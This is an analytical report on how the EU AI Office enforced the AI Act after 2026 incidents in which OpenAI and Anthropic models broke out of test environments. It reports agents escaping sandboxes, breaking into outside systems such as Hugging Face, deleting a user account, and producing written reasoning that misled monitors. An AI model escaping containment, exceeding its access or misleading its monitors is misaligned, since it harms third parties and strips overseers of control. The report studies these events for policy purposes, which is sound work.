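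None of those bans covers a model that breaks into someone else's computers during a test, so Reuters' figure is more than double the one that applies to OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Worldwide annual turnover | Ceiling for model providers (Article 101) | Ceiling for banned practices (Article 99) |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €35 million |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €350 million |
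| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €3.5 billion |

For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the mistake amounts to €2 billion. The fixed amounts matter only when turnover is below €500 million, because the percentage then gives a smaller sum.

The calculation uses the company's whole turnover for the previous financial year, including income unrelated to AI, so the ceiling is particularly high for a company like Google. But these are maximum amounts. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made, including under the Code of Practice. All three companies whose models entered outside systems have signed the Code's safety chapter, which could help them if they followed it.

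The timing of the break-ins could also limit a fine. The break-ins that the two companies disclosed in July happened before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A company could argue that the Commission cannot fine it under a provision that did not yet apply. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if it could point to a failure that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment the company had still not corrected.

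### What the Commission asked in August

Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it got the power to do so. Until then he had found its approach "very cooperative". All the providers he describes had to answer questions about general compliance, and those whose models pose systemic risk also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

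News reports differ on which companies received which questions. According to a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and security, and later asked for more information about transparency and copyright. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen the same week, reported both sets of questions together. It said the Commission asked some developers of "the most advanced" models to explain their safety practices, and asked the group of more than 30 companies about copyright.

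Euractiv's version is more convincing. It explains the long list by reporting that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Many others had published only brief summaries. Finding 30 companies to question about Article 55 would be hard, since the people who drafted the Code's safety chapter expected the strictest rules to cover only 5 to 15. Mätzler's account also fits, because he too describes the safety questions as an addition for providers of the most capable models.

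The figure of "more than 30 companies" is therefore poor evidence of how closely the EU is checking AI safety, because the number that had to answer safety questions is unknown and was probably much smaller. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Commission had also written to Chinese companies, but it is unclear from the story whether the Commission asked them about safety or only about copyright.

Another reason the safety letters did not go to everyone, she told Euractiv, was that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with some providers. This is reasonable if those companies had told the AI Office what it needed to know. But it also means a company could avoid a formal request, and the risk of a fine for a misleading answer, by being forthcoming in private. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a letter.

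The safety questions covered three topics, and Virkkunen named them again in her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel on 9 October and in her speech in Dublin on 14 October:

- Security. In August Virkkunen described this as protecting models and the buildings and machines they run on, so that neither humans nor AI could steal a model. To the panel she added a point much closer to the summer's events: whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.
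- External evaluation. The Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside testers and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- Monitoring of use. This concerned how companies keep track of what people do with a model after its release.

Constantin, who reports Virkkunen's remarks to the panel, writes that she was describing the first requests. The August letters therefore seem to have included the question about containment, although she spoke mainly of theft at the time. The containment question was the most useful one for the break-ins. Monitoring customers would not have caught any of them, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests caused them. The question about outside testers is somewhat relevant to Anthropic's case, where a misunderstanding with its partner Irregular left the internet connection open. But the problem there was who had checked the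 connection, and it had little to do with access to the model.

### The questions about the break-ins

The August letters dealt with the companies' practices in general. By 9 October, the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins themselves, according to a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX on FinanzNachrichten.de.

Virkkunen did not name either company at the International AI Summit in Dublin five days later. She said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and listed the three topics. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives a longer quotation, in which she also said that AI must remain under human control and that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

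That day Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies. According to Euronews, they had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission has since confirmed the requests, but only Euronews has reported that the Office found the documents insufficient. Both companies had by then published unusually long accounts of what went wrong. However, companies leave out of such accounts whatever they think irrelevant or embarrassing, and Anthropic's first account, in July, did not mention a deleted user account.

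In November, the European Commission wrote that it had asked about every instance in which models "breached containment", whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Uuk summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that lists similar questions and one more, about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

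It is not entirely clear how many times the Commission wrote to them. Members of the Scientific Panel contributed questions after their meeting of 9 October, but the German report shows that the Commission had already demanded information by then. Rapporteur also described the November questions as a request for "additional" information. Most likely, there were at least two rounds, and the experts' questions went into the later one.

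These questions are better than the ones from August, at least for this purpose, because they cover every breach, including those that didn't make headlines. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, and OpenAI's agents had taken over the disused German wiki months before the attack on Hugging Face. A company can report only what it has found, but a formal question about all its incidents gives it a strong reason to search properly, because it could later face a fine for an incomplete answer.

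The question about effects in the EU has a partly legal purpose. An order to reduce a systemic risk depends on concern about a risk "at Union level", which will be easier for the Commission to argue if a break-in reached European organisations or their customers. Anthropic has not named the countries of the organisations its models entered, but the Commission could learn them from the replies long before the public does.

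Both companies have already published lists of their changes in practice, so the useful part of the question is about risk assessment. Article 55 requires a provider to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and a company that strengthened its sandboxes without reconsidering why it had expected the old ones to hold would have missed part of the problem. The Commission can compare the replies with the safety frameworks that the companies sent it under the Code of Practice to see whether either company revised its framework.

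The question about monitoring is the most forward-looking, because both companies now depend heavily on automatic monitors. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, which can mislead them as well as inform them, as Anthropic found with the record of the Mythos 5 incident. If newer models also reveal less of their reasoning or act on more than they write down, the remedies both companies adopted after the summer will get weaker as the models get more capable. The answer would help the Commission decide whether to trust those remedies.

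### Where the cases stood in December

On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. But a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

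The two statements are compatible. News reports had used words such as "investigating" since October, and in the everyday sense they were right. Legally, though, a request for information is not an accusation, and the Commission can send one to a company that has followed every rule. Opening proceedings would mean that the Commission was considering a fine, but it could find a violation only in a final decision, after giving the company a chance to respond.

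| Step | Position of OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information | Sent; both companies have replied |
| Evaluation of a model by the AI Office | None announced |
| Order to reduce risks, or to restrict or withdraw a model | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | Not open; possible in December or January |
| Preliminary findings | None |
| Decision that a company violated the Act, or a fine | None |

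There is even less to report about the other companies. On 9 October Virkkunen said she was assessing the replies to the August requests, but the Commission has not announced any decision based on them.

Virkkunen's claim that the Commission is questioning companies is therefore true, and by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the right things. Whether the companies change anything as a result depends on what it does next. The civil society groups behind November's open letter want it to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. An evaluation would add the most, because everything the Commission has learned from its requests so far comes from the companies themselves. It can begin one under Article 92 if it finds their latest replies insufficient too.

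Bloomberg's sources also indicated that the Commission might treat the break-ins as the companies' failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The companies' obvious defence is that the Act exempts research, and several legal experts think this exemption puts the tests outside the Commission's authority.

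## Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

Virkkunen's claim that the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle is largely right for models that companies sell in the EU, but probably wrong for models they never sell. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2 of the Act exempts most testing before release. The Commission therefore has a good case where the tested model was already on sale, but a poor one over the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

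### The exemptions for research and testing

The most relevant provision, Article 2(8), exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the work must still comply with other EU law.

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Unlike Article 2(8), it still applies once the model is in use. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

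The scientific exemption is narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that science must be the model's "sole" purpose. He adds that recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs in the Act's preamble, treats "product-oriented" research separately. EU chemicals law similarly defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up production as product development. By analogy, a small model trained to exhibit one particular fault so that researchers can study it would be scientific, but work on better training methods for commercial models would not. Pistillo concedes that size is an imperfect guide, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large.

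OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests are product-oriented work, because they inform decisions about release, so the companies' better defence is Article 2(8).

Lawmakers had Article 2 open for amendment shortly before the scandal. The amending regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026, 13 days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The testing exemption was still in the law in October, when lawyers and officials were arguing about it.

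### The companies' side

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny, which relays the interview, also quotes him as saying the law "never envisaged" rogue agents escaping from tests. He thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach.

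The Act's definitions support Scannell because they depend on supply, and OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with anything. A company places a model on the market only when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". Putting a system into service also means supplying it, either to a user or for the company's own use in the EU.

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release. He thinks the difficulty is that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. That works for toys, which can hardly hurt a child in another country before they are sold, but an unsold AI agent with an internet connection can do harm anywhere. This is a good reason to change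 the law, but it doesn't allow a court to ignore an article that lawmakers adopted.

### The Commission's side

The Commission told Soares that the duties for each of the most advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This follows the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which treat everything the same company does to a model after that run, before or after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. The company must assess the model's risks continuously, with more thorough checks before key decisions. The guidelines are based on recitals 114 and 115 of the Act, which call for safety measures and cybersecurity throughout a model's life cycle.

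Two articles support the Commission better than the recitals do. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Under Article 52, they may have to notify the Commission about a model before they have trained it. This early notice would make little sense if Article 2(8) suspended every duty until release. Lexis+, a legal information service, notes that a Commission question-and-answer paper also said that some duties concern the development stage, explicitly or by implication.

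The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is clearer still. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise in a recital that they should manage risks during development, before a model reaches the market. They also commit to deciding whether to proceed with development, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

These texts do not carry equal weight:

| Text | Side it helps | Legal weight |
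|---|---|---|
| Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63) | Companies | Binding |
| Articles 52 and 55 | Commission | Binding, but only on providers that the Act covers in the first place |
| Recitals 25 and 97 | Each side in part | Courts use recitals to interpret an article, but not to override it |
| Recitals 112, 114 and 115 | Commission | The same |
| Guidelines of July 2025 | Commission | Not binding on companies, though the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
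| Code of Practice | Commission | Voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance |

The binding articles can be reconciled if a company that brings a model to the EU market takes on duties that also cover the model's development, while a model that never reaches that market stays outside the Act. This reading gives Articles 52 and 55 a purpose without making Article 2(8) meaningless. Pistillo similarly separates the duties a company has before it releases a covered model from the question of whether the Act covers a purely internal model. The reading doesn't settle whether the Commission can intervene during a dangerous test or only review the test once the model is on the market.

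A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews claimed less than Virkkunen does, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said that if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market", "then the AI Act becomes enforceable", and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and Euronews reports that the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

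The comparison is sensible, but the legal test it supports is not in the Act. Under Article 2, the law applies when a model is placed on the market. Impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, where it helps describe how serious a risk must be, but it does not determine which models the law covers. The official also concedes a good deal, because under this position the Commission would not act on a reckless test that happened not to leak.

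The Commission has already applied the Act to at least one escape. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language. The report could be required only if the Act applied, but the case would be weak evidence about the exemption if the models were already on sale. OpenAI did report the takeover of the German wiki, but it may have done so as a precaution, without accepting that it had to.

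### A released model in an internal test

GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, was already on sale. Article 2(8) settles this case in the Commission's favour because it exempts only testing "prior to" release. A company testing a model it already sells in the EU cannot rely on that exemption.

Under the guidelines, a model remains the same model throughout its development, sale and use. OpenAI could still argue that the copies it tested were not the product it sold because they lacked the usual filters against hacking, but this argument is weak. The Code of Practice specifically recommends testing with the fewest safeguards, and it would be strange if following that recommendation let a company escape the Act.

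The harder questions are factual. Sol's known actions are probably enough for the Commission to ask whether OpenAI reported a serious incident and whether it had assessed the risk of running such tests. The rest of the attack may be harder to attribute to Sol, since the prototype powered nearly all the other agents. Still, the Commission can pursue OpenAI over Sol without winning the wider argument about testing.

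### An unreleased version of a released model

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January, and Anthropic later released the finished model. Whether the Act covers the break-in depends on what counts as one "model", because Article 2(8) exempts only what happens before that model reaches the market.

If no version of the model was on sale in January, the test came before release, and Anthropic has the better argument about the test itself. But once Anthropic released the model, Article 55 required it to assess the risks that stemmed from development, and to do so again in August, when it discovered the break-in. The Commission would therefore struggle to punish Anthropic for letting the model out during the January test, though it could reasonably ask whether the company had taken the incident into account since then.

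The Commission has a stronger case if the tested version came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale. Under the guidelines, both versions would count as one model, and Anthropic would have placed it on the market before the test. On that reading, the exemption would no longer have applied.

The argument rests on guidelines that do not bind companies, and it makes the reach of the law depend on whether versions share a training run, which developers seldom disclose. A company could also regain the exemption by starting a new pre-training run for its next version. The two sides' cases are about equally strong, though the Commission's is slightly stronger if the versions do share a training run.

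### A new model never sold in the EU

OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and one of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model. Article 2(1)(a) is decisive here because it applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The companies therefore have a much stronger argument than their critics on whether the Act covers these models, and they hardly need the exemption for testing.

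The Commission has two ways to argue that a company has placed an internal model on the market, both based on recital 97. Its guidelines count a model as placed on the market if it is used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". The second ground may not cover an attack that exposed Europeans' data. The recital only exempts internal uses that are inessential and affect nobody's rights, which doesn't mean that the Act covers every other internal use. A break-in during a test is also hard to describe as an internal process.

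The other argument rests on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls a version of this rule a "legal fiction" and criticises the guidelines for not explaining its limits. The European Commission says that an AI agent will typically count as an AI system. A developer whose staff use an agent built on its model has therefore arguably put a system into service, and so placed the model on the market.

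Pistillo finds this argument persuasive, partly because it would be perverse for the Act to cover weaker internal systems but not the most capable ones. Companies can also keep powerful models in-house for a long time, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But putting a system into service, by definition, requires use in the EU for the system's intended purpose. A few OpenAI employees used the prototype, and the argument fails unless some of them worked in the EU. A test before any such use would still be exempt.

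A more promising argument concerns the models OpenAI sells. Article 55 requires a provider to protect its covered models and their infrastructure, and OpenAI's agents also got into the company's own research systems. If that intrusion endangered the covered models or their infrastructure, it would not matter that the agents themselves were outside the Act. The Commission has not publicly made this argument, and it would address OpenAI's own security more than the harm to Hugging Face.

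### Does an escape count as real-world testing?

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so the companies could not rely on its exemption if an escape counted as such a test. An escape is unlikely to count, because Article 3 defines this testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements (European Union, 2024).

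An escaped agent is outside the laboratory, but little else about the incident fits the Act's definition of real-world testing. Nobody intended the agents to attack Hugging Face or used the attack to check compliance with the Act. Lawmakers were thinking of supervised trials. The procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, which reproduces the Act's text, covers only certain high-risk systems and requires a testing plan.

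Anthropic's incidents come a little closer, because the internet connection was open from the start, though the company believed it was closed. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 comes closer still, because the internet access was deliberate, but the institute was not checking compliance with EU law.

The definition gives the Commission one possible argument. Real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market provided that it meets the Act's conditions, and an escape meets none of them. But losing this protection does not automatically mean that a company has placed the system on the market, and the Commission would still have to show that the company supplied it.

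### Ways to close the gap

The quickest change would be for the Commission to revise the guidelines, which it has promised to review in light of new technology and its enforcement experience. It could explain how it treats escapes and shared training runs, but it could not use the guidelines to extend the Act to models that Article 2 excludes.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators could check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code of Practice. He also wants them to spell out the measures they might require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. This would address future tests better than a recall, which a company can avoid by saying it has shut down the model and moved on to another. But the Code is voluntary, and a signatory could argue that the Act does not oblige it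 to follow the Code for an exempt model.

Some members of the European Parliament want firmer rules. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has strong powers, though he described its power to restrict or recall as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market". He doesn't want to ban research, but he told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility", with enforcement and fines large enough to deter.

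Liability law could create a similar incentive by making companies pay for the damage. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, but Gori points out that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for a company to say that it did not want the harm, or whether the authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it. Examining precautions would be much better here, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wanted the break-ins and both admit that their precautions were weak.

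Amending the AI Act would be the surest remedy. California's Senate Bill 53, as Pistillo notes, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their most advanced models. The EU could add a similar duty for models above its compute threshold. A narrower amendment could end the testing exemption when a model reaches systems outside its developer's control, which would write the anonymous official's position into law. The broader duty would be more useful because it would apply before a model reached those systems. But it would also bring more research under supervision, which lawmakers tried to avoid when they wrote the exemptions.

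Until lawmakers amend the Act, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines. A case could reach the EU courts if the Commission fined a company and the company challenged the decision, but a final judgment might take years. There may never be one if OpenAI and Anthropic offer binding commitments and the Commission accepts them. The next company whose unreleased model escapes would then be able to raise the same defence.

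## Whether the AI Office has the staff and speed for the task

Even where the AI Act clearly covers a model, the Commission needs people who can test it and recognise an evasive answer from its developer. Most of that work falls to one unit of the AI Office, which had about 40 staff in 2026.

### How many people supervise the models

Published staff figures for the AI Office range from 36 to more than 140 because they count different groups. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page listed more than 125 staff in six units in May 2026. Most units work on subjects such as robotics, innovation and health care. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit matter most for enforcement.

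Before the Commission's new powers began in August, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked Virkkunen whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Agence Europe, she replied that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, and that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also helps her department.

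Stan reported the figure of 36 in late July for the "evaluation unit". The Commission lists no unit of that name, so this was probably the safety unit too. In late September the New York Times counted about 40 people there, according to Uuk. Vacancies or different ways of counting could explain the difference. The unit seems to have been about the same size before and after the summer's break-ins.

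The drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected the strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 companies. If they do, 40 staff working on nothing else would amount to between three and eight officials for each company. Those officials would have to check all of the company's reports and evaluate its models.

The staffing is thin, but a small team can learn a lot if it has good access. Three outside researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and explained the Hugging Face attack better than either company had at first.

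### The hiring plans

McNeil (2026) reported for the Associated Press on 31 July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. But the Commission's own recruitment notices suggest that most of the growth will come later.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that there will be about 40 openings for contract staff in 2027, mainly in the safety and compliance units. Applications closed on 8 September, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment depending on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. The 38 people in the Associated Press story may well be meant to fill these posts.

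Another notice, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), sought an administrative assistant for the compliance unit, whose main tasks might include helping to organise the recruitment of enforcement staff. Applications were open until 17 August, two weeks after the Commission gained its powers.

Some of the new staff will also have other work. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan for 53 extra people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under official supervision. The figures of 38, 40 and 53 probably overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake.

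If the Commission filled all 40 posts in 2027, put everyone in the safety unit and lost nobody, the unit would have about 80 people, still fewer than the 100 that the Code's chairs asked for. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to expand its enforcement team from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units together.

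The Office appears to have missed a hiring goal before. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In 2026, Virkkunen put the total at "more than 140".

Transformer blamed uncompetitive pay and slow hiring at the Commission. Recent vacancies had offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Office had also been looking for a lead scientific adviser since 2024, and the post was still empty about nine months after applications closed. Mätzler reports that the Office has since filled it.

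The Commission also limits who can apply. Contract staff must be EU citizens with a good knowledge of two EU languages, which excludes most of the people who have tested advanced models at American companies or at the UK's AI Security Institute. The Scientific Panel partly makes up for this with members from outside the EU, but they advise part-time. Contract staff also start on a one-year contract, with extensions up to six. Still, the safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute in its early days, so the pay doesn't put everyone off.

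### Money and outside contractors

Transformer also cites figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that put the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million. The UK institute began with £100 million, more than twice as much. These sums don't show what either body spends in a year, and the EU money has to fund an office that also promotes AI.

The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a planned €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for contractors to help the Office monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The work would include support for evaluations under Article 92. Contracting is probably the quickest way to get more testers, because specialist firms already employ them and they don't have to pass an EU selection test.

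The Office still needs good officials when it uses contractors, because somebody has to decide what to test, notice when a contractor's method is weak, and defend the result if a company challenges it in court. Anthropic's incidents also show what can go wrong when two organisations share responsibility for a test. If the Office's contractors test models with reduced safeguards, they will need to prevent a similar break-in. The Commission seems to understand this, as the specialists it wants to hire in 2027 include people with experience in AI security and in testing for loss of control.

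### How the UK institute compares

The AI Security Institute is the usual comparison because it is also a public body that tests the most advanced models. The latest figures for it in Transformer's report are from August 2025, a year earlier than those for the EU's safety unit.

| Group | Date | Staff | Who the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole EU AI Office | Before August 2026 | More than 140 | All six units, including those that promote AI |
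| EU AI safety unit | September 2026 | About 40 | Technical and other staff |
| Whole UK AI Security Institute | August 2025 | About 250 | All staff |
| Technical staff at the UK institute | August 2025 | About 90 | Technical staff only |

Technical staff are a better basis for comparison than total staff. Comparing the UK institute's 250 people with the EU unit's 40 exaggerates the difference, because the unit is only one part of the AI Office, while using the Office's full 140 hides most of the difference, because many of them don't work on safety. If a majority of the unit's 40 people are technical, it has between 21 and 40 technical staff, so the UK institute had at least twice as many and perhaps four times as many.

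The institute recruits people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles and can pay above normal civil service rates. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was set up to work like one of the "great startups within government". At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025.

But the institute has no equivalent British law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on research. The AI Office also has to write guidelines, handle complaints and build cases that will survive in court, which makes its smaller technical team look like a bigger weakness. However, the Office can legally demand documents and access to models, so it can learn things that a better-staffed body without that power might never see.

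More staff don't guarantee safer tests either. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the UK institute's exercises.

### Is the Commission too slow?

Voss made the most politically awkward criticism after the Hugging Face attack. He is an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and belongs to her German party, the CDU. According to Uuk's summary of a Politico report, Voss said on a podcast that the Commission's working methods don't suit such a fast-changing field and that enforcement of the AI Act is "not on the level" he would like. He also complained that the Commission has neglected AI liability since its term began.

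Voss was asking for more staff long before the break-ins, so his complaint is more than a reaction to them. The record since August supports part of it. The AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to, which is quick for EU enforcement. It was slower on the break-ins. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and by 9 October the Commission had demanded information about them. The Commission was still asking for more in November and assessing the replies in early December, by which time both companies had changed how they run such tests.

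Some of that delay is reasonable, because the Commission gained its powers in the middle of the scandal and a rushed case might fail in court. Voss also spoke before the demands about the break-ins became public, so he may have underestimated what officials were already doing.

The Commission usually replies to critics that the Act gives it enough power, and AFP reported this reply in early October. Before August, members of the European Parliament doubted that the rules could deal with Anthropic's Mythos models, and Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, gave them much the same answer. According to Agence Europe, she listed the Commission's upcoming powers and added that "in extreme cases, we may also restrict the availability of the model". These statements are true, but they don't address Voss's doubts about how the Commission works and enforces the law.

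In late September, Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang reported in The New York Times, after more than 20 interviews, that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between policymaking and technology. According to Uuk's summary, they describe the AI Act as a former blueprint that has become a cautionary tale, and say that limited staff and budgets are hampering its enforcement.

The claim that the gap is one of the widest ever is hard to test, but the point about staff is easier to confirm because Virkkunen's own figure for the safety unit is close to theirs. Their account also suggests a political cause. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, because doing so could be costly if other countries did not follow. If officials are waiting for political backing before they confront a large American company, hiring another 40 people would not make them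 much faster.

### Can the Office check what companies tell it?

The civil society groups behind November's open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, address this problem more directly. In Uuk's summary, they want full enforcement of the Act and the Code of Practice, and the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties rely on what companies declare about themselves.

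Verification is the more important demand, because the Commission can't sensibly decide whether to fine a company until it knows whether the company's account is accurate. The Commission's planned contracts and its recruitment of people to run evaluations are a start. But by early December it had not announced any evaluation of its own, so the letter's claim that the system relies on self-declaration was still largely right.

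Two reviews by METR show how much outside reviewers depend on access to a company's information. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's October review covered the danger of misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic and colleagues could read the internal version of Anthropic's report for this review, but had no other inside information. They made small changes to their wording after feedback from Anthropic, but none to their conclusions.

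Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because the company's training and safeguards worked well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The material that Anthropic withheld from the public included examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in that version was true. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help somebody evade it. That is an argument for letting a regulator see them in confidence.

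METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. The section it reviewed covers AI that speeds up AI development. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But after seeing extensive private data, it thought Anthropic had understated the speed-up and found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

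The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not clearly show what extra access adds. But the November findings concern whether a model has reached a level that should trigger more caution, a judgement the Code leaves to companies. An official who saw only the company's conclusion would have had little reason to question it.

Even then, outsiders could not see everything METR saw, because Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review. METR could disclose when Anthropic had redacted something and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

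The AI Office can legally demand documents that METR could see only with a company's consent. But these are still the company's own documents, which is also what METR had in October. To get closer to what METR had in November, the Office would have to request the underlying data and have staff available to work through it.

When Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins, its first scan flagged 9.2 million records for a closer look. Anthropic had Claude review them. At one minute per record, 40 officials working 1,600 hours a year each would need almost two and a half years to read them all. The Office could check a random sample by hand, which would reveal common problems but could easily miss four incidents among millions of records. To repeat the whole search, it would need suitable AI tools and enough computing power to run them, preferably without relying on a model from the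 company under investigation.

Outside scrutiny can also help before the outsiders check anything. Anthropic found the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 only because it was assembling records to share with METR. A company that expects a regulator to inspect its files has a similar reason to check them first.

According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful to a small office. Some OpenAI employees knew in late May that agents had reached the internet, weeks before anyone outside the company did. If one of them had reported it, officials would have known where to look, and finding that out is often harder than examining the evidence.

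### The complaint that the rules are a burden

Many technology companies, by contrast, call the Act outdated or too demanding, and some European scientists share their concern about excessive regulation. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October from European entrepreneurs and scientists, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" first among five priorities for EU leaders.

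The Commission conceded part of this argument when it delayed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus. It has not conceded that the rules for the most capable models are outdated. The summer's events mostly support that position, because the Code had already listed the dangers involved. The exemption for testing before release is a better example of an outdated rule, though it spares companies work.

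Preparing documents costs money, which is especially hard on smaller developers, and that cost doesn't depend much on how many officials read them, but the risk of an inspection does depend on staffing. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to act selectively and mostly on complaints, so a complaint would be a greater risk to a company than a random audit. This suits companies nobody complains about, but it is unfair to those that spend money on compliance while a competitor neglects it.

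A larger office could even make the rules less burdensome for companies, for example by ruling more quickly on a company's claim that its model was wrongly classified under the compute threshold.

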